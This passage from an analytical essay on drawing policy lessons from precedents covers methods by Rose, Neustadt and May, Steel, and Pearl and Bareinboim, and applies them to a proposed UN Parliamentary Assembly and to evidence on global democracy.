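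Building the model is the most useful step, because the borrower has to write down what the programme needs before copying the parts that are easy to see. Building one for the Tamil Nadu nutrition project would have meant asking who bought and served the food. The search is the weak point, because people look for lessons in places that feel close to them, and Rose argues in another paper that this closeness is more psychological than geographical. He also warns that poorer countries tend to copy what rich countries do now, when they should look at what those countries did to become rich. Lodge and James (2003), in *The limitations of 'policy transfer' and 'lesson drawing' for public policy research*, doubt that lesson-drawing is distinct from ordinary policy-making, though that matters little to someone who only wants a checklist.

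In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had advised presidents, and the historian Ernest May offered busy officials a quicker method. Officials first separate what they know about the present situation from what is unclear and what they presume. They then list how each past case that comes to mind resembles the present and how it differs. In 1976, for example, American officials feared that a new swine flu would repeat the pandemic of 1918, and they vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. A list of differences would have shown that doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that killed many flu patients in 1918, and that nobody had found the new virus spreading outside one army base.

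Listing the differences between a precedent and the present case slows people down, which is useful when a crisis brings one vivid case to mind. But the list doesn't show which differences matter. In 1965, George Ball's objections to using Korea as a precedent for Vietnam amounted to a list of differences, but his colleagues kept using it.

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book largely about applying results from animals to people, the philosopher Daniel Steel proposed a way to decide which differences matter. He suggested dividing the process from cause to result into stages and comparing the two cases only at the stages where they are likely to differ. Aflatoxin, a poison from mould on nuts and grain, causes liver cancer in rats but rarely in mice. The liver turns the poison into a form that damages DNA and then neutralises some of it, and mice are much better than rats at neutralising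 it. People resemble rats at that stage, so rats are the better guide, and there is no need to compare traits such as fur or diet. Comparing a late stage also covers many earlier differences, because those can affect the result only through the later stages.

Researchers can make only half of this comparison when the institution is new. They can test human liver cells, but they can't observe the third stage of a process in an agency that doesn't exist. At best, they can study the ministries, companies or voters who would have to act at that stage, since those usually exist already.

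Morse recommends that designers identify what kind of cooperation problem they face before they choose a model. This helps them avoid treating a rule that nobody wants to break as a precedent for one that everybody does. They should then ask whether the new body needs to provide common standards, information about what states are doing, a regular place to negotiate, or stronger consequences for breaking the rules. The answer can lead to models that few people would think of. For instance, designers who want consequences for rule-breaking without a court could study the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and keeps a blacklist of countries that fall short. Banks do less business with listed countries, so the list has consequences even though the task force can't fine anyone.

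Morse finally asks about the limits of each example, including the political context in which it arose. She is right to ask this, but she gives no test for when a difference is too large. Her method also assumes that each example achieved what people credit it with.

People can also learn too little from a precedent. In one example from Bardach's *The Extrapolation Problem*, the public agencies in a county jointly hire a goatherd, whose animals eat the vegetation that could feed a wildfire. Hiring together gives the agencies bargaining power and keeps the price down. A second county copies the arrangement successfully, but its agencies don't notice that they could also plan fire prevention together. Someone who checked only whether the old result recurred would count this as a complete success.

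### Carrying a result to a new setting

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out mathematically when researchers can carry a result from one setting to another. In the simplest case, the settings differ only in how common some condition is. The forecaster takes the result found under each condition and averages these results, weighting each by how common the condition is in the new setting:

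*P\**(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × *P\**(*z*)

Here *x* is the policy, *y* the outcome and *z* the condition, and Σ means summing over all the conditions. The asterisk marks the new setting. The term "do(*x*)" means that someone introduces the policy. This differs from finding places that already have it, because those places may have been unusual to begin with.

Suppose a rule succeeds 80 per cent of the time where monitoring is cheap and 20 per cent where it is expensive. If monitoring is cheap in nine out of ten cases in the new setting, the forecast success rate is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20, or 74 per cent. If it is cheap in only one case in ten, the forecast is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 20, or 26 per cent. The rule's average success rate in the old setting would therefore be misleading unless the new setting had the same mix of cases.

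Now suppose that in some of the new cases nobody can monitor the rule at all, and that this never happened in the old setting. The formula needs a success rate for those cases and there is none to put in. If they make up 30 per cent of the total, their success rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, so the forecast becomes a range:

| Monitoring cheap | Monitoring expensive | Monitoring impossible | Forecast success |
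|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 74% |
| 10% | 90% | 0% | 26% |
| 60% | 10% | 30% | 50–80% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0–100% |

More data from the old setting would not narrow the ranges in the last two rows. A theory of why monitoring matters might narrow them, but the forecast would then rest on the theory instead of the precedent.

### Six fatal conditions

The formula can fail if the policy didn't cause the old results, if those results wouldn't hold in the new setting, or if the new setting contains something nobody has observed. Any of six conditions can ruin a forecast in one of these ways or reduce it to a prediction of failure. These conditions don't rule out the uses Hatz found for nuclear history, which need much less similarity between the old and new cases.

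A precedent can be useless if it succeeded because of the cases it was given. For example, a regional court might hear a dispute only if both governments agree. Out of 100 disputes, governments bring 20 and obey the ruling in 18, so compliance is 90 per cent. Reformers then propose a court that would hear all 100. The old record covers only the disputes that governments were most prepared to lose. If they obeyed half of the other 80 rulings, overall compliance would be 58 per cent, and if they obeyed a tenth, it would be 26 per cent. Researchers cannot tell from the old court's record which figure is more likely. Selection is less serious when researchers can measure it, because they can then discount the record accordingly.

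Intelsat may have succeeded because of joint ownership, because the United States controlled the rockets, or because a single manager awarded the contracts. All three were present, so the outcome alone can't show which one was responsible. If each is equally likely to be the real cause and a proposal shares only one, there is a one in three chance that the precedent applies. Records of why people acted as they did can help identify the cause, as can other cases in which some of the possible causes were missing.

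**A different incentive structure.** The Financial Action Task Force's blacklist has an effect because banks have their own reasons to avoid listed countries, where a careless transaction can lead to a heavy fine. A human rights body could publish a blacklist in the same form, but banks would have much less reason to act on it. Incentives matter more than most conditions because they affect whether people try to make a rule work or get round it, so evidence about willing participants is a poor guide to how unwilling ones will behave.

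When a support factor is missing, the formula still applies, and it predicts that the policy will do little or nothing. The precedent is useless only if designers can't supply the missing factor or find a substitute. In another of Bardach's examples, a programme might have worked in a second county if officials had added a public education campaign or persuaded community leaders to set an example. But nobody could supply or find a substitute for the military defeat that opened Iraq to nuclear inspectors.

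A precedent can be useless when a proposal would operate at a scale or speed outside past experience. If all 200 people at a town meeting speak for three minutes, the meeting lasts ten hours. With 2,000 people it would last a hundred hours, so a larger town needs representatives, which is a different institution. Speed can have a similar effect. After the stock market crash of October 1987, American exchanges adopted rules to halt all trading if the market fell too far in a day. On 6 May 2010, prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The main index fell by about 9 per cent, too little to trigger a halt, although some shares briefly sold for a cent. Regulators then added halts for single shares that moved sharply within five minutes. A precedent can still be useful if its result doesn't depend on scale or speed, but showing that requires evidence from a wide range of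 sizes or speeds.

People who have learned from a precedent will not respond to a similar institution as people did to the first. In 2003 Libya agreed to give up its nuclear weapons programme in return for better relations with the West, and American officials recommended the deal as a model for North Korea. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's foreign ministry described the deal as a way of disarming Libya before attacking it. The same offer could not have the same effect on North Korea's government after it had seen what happened to Gaddafi's. Learning can also help a proposal, as when negotiators avoid a known mistake.

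### A parliament for the United Nations

A proposed United Nations Parliamentary Assembly (UNPA) would bring elected politicians into an organisation that now consists of governments, which makes it a modern case of the domestic analogy. In *A UN Parliamentary Assembly*, the campaign We The Peoples suggests that the assembly begin as an advisory body of members from national parliaments. Voters would later elect it directly, and its powers could grow. The campaign cites Africa's Pan-African Parliament and the European Parliament as evidence that such a body can work.

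Many advisory assemblies already show that politicians from different countries can meet, debate and vote in one chamber, so nobody needs the European Parliament to establish this. The campaign's more ambitious claim is that an advisory assembly can grow into a powerful one, and the European Parliament is by far the best example of that. It began in 1952 as an assembly for the European Coal and Steel Community, with members from six national parliaments. Voters first elected it directly in 1979, and it now shares power over most European Union laws and the budget with the member governments.

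Rose's warning about copying what rich countries do now applies here too. A UN assembly would have to resemble the European one of 1952, which already had one serious power. It could, with a two-thirds majority, dismiss the High Authority, the executive that gave binding orders to coal and steel companies. The campaign's plan for an advisory UN body includes no comparable power.

The political scientist Mathias Koenig-Archibugi examines why the European assembly gained more powers. Koenig-Archibugi (2011), in *Is global democracy possible?*, notes that governments sometimes made European decision-making less efficient by strengthening the parliament, so efficiency is a poor explanation. He relies on research by Berthold Rittberger, who found that governments were worried about democratic legitimacy. In Steel's terms, the process had roughly these stages:

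1. Governments gave a European body power to make binding rules.
2. National parliaments lost control over those rules.
3. Governments that regarded parliamentary control as necessary saw this loss as a problem.
4. They gave the European assembly some of the missing control.

The UN differs at most of these stages. Its General Assembly mainly makes recommendations, so national parliaments have lost little control to it. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the five permanent members would have to agree to any treaty change that limited its powers. All six founders of the European assembly were parliamentary democracies, whereas many UN members don't hold free elections and have no reason to worry about a lack of parliamentary control. The UN therefore lacks both the incentives and an important support factor.

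The European Parliament is also an unusual success. *The rise of international Parliaments* (Schimmelfennig, Winzen and colleagues, 2021) reports that more and more international organisations have set up parliamentary bodies, but that these have generally remained powerless, with an advisory role at best. The book's explanation is that governments use them to make an organisation look more legitimate. A government with that aim achieves it when the assembly opens, and gains nothing by giving the assembly power. Rocabert, Schimmelfennig and colleagues (2019), in *The Rise of International Parliamentary Institutions*, expect general-purpose organisations to be the ones that create parliaments. That is mildly encouraging for the UN campaign, although the UN has had a very general purpose for 80 years without creating a parliament.

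The Pan-African Parliament is probably the better precedent, because the African Union, like the UN, includes both democracies and authoritarian governments. Its founders also planned for it to grow from an advisory body into a legislature. More than twenty years after its first session, it still can't pass binding laws, as The African's *PAP fiddles while Africa's political economic turmoil mounts* (2026) reports. In 2014 African leaders adopted the Malabo Protocol, which would extend the parliament's powers but needs 28 ratifications. The parliament's *Central African Republic ratifies the Malabo Protocol* announced the fifteenth, and The African's *Reimagining PAP From Symbolic to Effective Governance* (2026) reports that the total was still 15 in May 2026. The latter article also explains that even under the protocol, the parliament would draft model laws for the heads of state to adopt.

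At the average pace since 2014, the other 13 ratifications would take about ten more years. They will probably take longer, since the most willing governments tend to ratify first. The European Parliament had no direct elections for its first 27 years, so it is too early to call the African parliament a permanent failure. But its record so far gives little support to the idea that an advisory assembly gains power just by existing long enough.

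Governments have also had time to study the European case. In 1952 few people could have known that a small assembly for coal and steel would become a legislature. Today the campaign's coordinator, Democracy Without Borders, openly describes the last step as "a real world parliament", so a government that doesn't want one has a reason to refuse even the harmless first step. Reluctance to share power may already be part of the problem in Africa, where The African finds many governments unwilling to cede even limited authority.

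Support in Europe may have weakened too. In 2017 the European Parliament, which had pressed for a UN parliamentary assembly for more than twenty years, asked EU governments to encourage a debate on one, according to Inter Press Service's *Lawmakers in Europe Want the UN to Debate a Parliamentary Assembly* (2017). In its *Recommendation on the 81st session of the United Nations General Assembly* (2026), the European Parliament asks for limits on the veto and a permanent EU seat on the Security Council but doesn't mention the assembly. Campaign groups still support the idea, and in a June 2026 declaration they urged governments to consider a UN parliamentary body, according to the UNPA Campaign's *Civil society declaration on SDG16 backs a UN parliamentary body* (2026).

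### Evidence from national democracies

Critics of global democracy often say that the world is too large, poor, unequal or diverse for it. Koenig-Archibugi tests these claims on countries. He counts something that has never existed as possible unless it would violate a necessary condition for which there is some empirical support. One clear exception is enough to show that a condition isn't necessary, and he finds exceptions to most of those that critics propose:

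- **Diversity.** A study of 166 countries found no significant effect of ethnic, linguistic or religious divisions on democracy.
- **Poverty.** Countries have become democratic at almost every level of income, although richer democracies last longer.
- **Inequality.** The world's Gini coefficient was about 64 on a scale of 0 to 100 in 1998. South Africa and Brazil, both democracies, were at about 59.
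- **Size.** In a study of more than 200 countries, larger ones did slightly better on several measures of democracy.

Koenig-Archibugi uses India to argue that a democracy can survive all of these disadvantages together, not just one at a time. When he wrote, India had nearly 1.2 billion people and 114 recorded languages, and about 80 per cent of its people had recently been living on less than two dollars a day, yet its democracy had lasted for decades.

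He finds one condition that does seem necessary, a certain amount of central political authority, and the world doesn't have enough of it. He argues that it need not amount to a full state. The early United States had no monopoly on force, and EU members mostly obey EU law although the Union has no army or police to enforce it. He also argues that such authority doesn't have to come from conquest or fear of an enemy, since European governments strengthened their parliament for other reasons. He concludes that global democracy may be unlikely but is not impossible.

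This argument is a sound answer to people who call a democratic world government impossible, because showing that something is possible requires only a modest likeness between the cases, but it can't support a forecast. India's democrats inherited courts, a civil service and an army in 1947, so India shows that democracy can survive poverty and diversity where central authority already exists. Every country in the data also had other countries around it. A world government would have no neighbours, and nobody has observed a democracy in that condition. It would face no danger of invasion, but its citizens would have nowhere to flee if it became a tyranny.

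Koenig-Archibugi (2024), in *The Universal Republic*, estimates whether democracy would last in a world state that could make binding laws, tax people and use force when necessary. Such a state would have far more power than an advisory UN assembly. He summarises the method in *A democratic global polity is more feasible and desirable than many think*, an article for Democracy Without Borders. He used machine learning to find features that predict whether democracy survives, with data from nearly 200 countries over several decades. He then applied the resulting models to an imaginary country with the whole world's population, income, inequality and diversity. The estimated chance of its democracy lasting was about average for countries that had been democratic at some time since 1900.

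The result weakens the common claim that a world state would inevitably end in tyranny or civil war. But it assumes that features such as inequality would have the same effects in a world state as in a country, which is the assumption in doubt. The data also come mainly from countries that already existed as units, and a new union of almost 200 states might be more fragile, as Gran Colombia was. Koenig-Archibugi stresses that the estimate applies only if a world state already exists. He cites a survey of about 42,000 people in which majorities in 16 of 17 countries supported a democratic world government. The exception was the United States, which could veto any change to the UN Charter.

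### Pilots, simulations and expiry dates

When no precedent is close enough, designers can try to produce their own evidence, most directly by running a pilot. In the late 1990s Mexico introduced cash grants for poor families who kept their children in school. Officials chose 320 of 506 villages at random to start early, and the rest joined about a year and a half later. Because the selection was random, researchers could attribute the extra rise in enrolment in the early villages to the grants.

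Few international institutions allow such a clean test. A pilot among volunteers has the same selection problem as a treaty among willing states, and a small trial may not show what happens at full scale. In 2021 campaigners organized the Global Assembly, an online discussion of climate change among about 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world. It showed that people with no shared language could deliberate with the help of interpreters. But because it had no official powers, it could not show whether governments would obey, or even listen to, an assembly that did.

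Simulations are cheaper and can cover conditions that have never occurred. In other studies of real conflicts, Green had people play the parties and negotiate. Their decisions matched the real ones about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for structured analogies. Designers could ask experienced diplomats to play governments that want to evade a draft treaty, and then close the loopholes the diplomats find. But a minister who stands to lose an election or a war may behave differently from a player who risks nothing.

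*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop at which 12 people studied how electricity, monopolies and labour-saving machines had changed societies. They also imagined two desirable futures with AI in 2045 and worked backwards to the steps that might lead there. The organisers thought the history made the discussion more imaginative and more realistic, but they had not designed the workshop to measure this. Such workshops can suggest policies worth testing, but they are not evidence that the policies would work.

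Governments can also start before they know what will work and make the arrangement easy to change. Intelsat's interim agreements, for example, committed members to negotiate new terms after a few years. The risk is that a temporary arrangement stays because nobody can agree on its replacement. Governments applied GATT "provisionally" for 47 years.

An expiry date is stricter, because the institution ends unless someone acts to keep it. In 1978 the US Congress allowed independent prosecutors to investigate senior officials, under a law that would lapse after five years unless Congress renewed it. Congress let it lapse in 1992, revived it in 1994 and let it expire for good in 1999, after presidents of both parties had faced long investigations. An expiry date is less suitable for an institution that has to make lasting promises. A company deciding whether to build a power station that will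 run for 40 years has little reason to plan around a carbon limit that may vanish in five. An expiry date also gives no protection against irreversible harm.

A UN parliamentary assembly would suit this kind of trial fairly well. According to We The Peoples, the General Assembly could create the body under its existing powers, so it could also limit the body to six years and require a vote to continue it. Before the assembly opened, governments could agree on what to measure, such as how often UN officials answered its questions or adopted its amendments. A fixed end date might also reassure governments that see the first step as a commitment to a world parliament. But the trial would test an advisory body, so it would reveal little about how the assembly would use the power to make laws.
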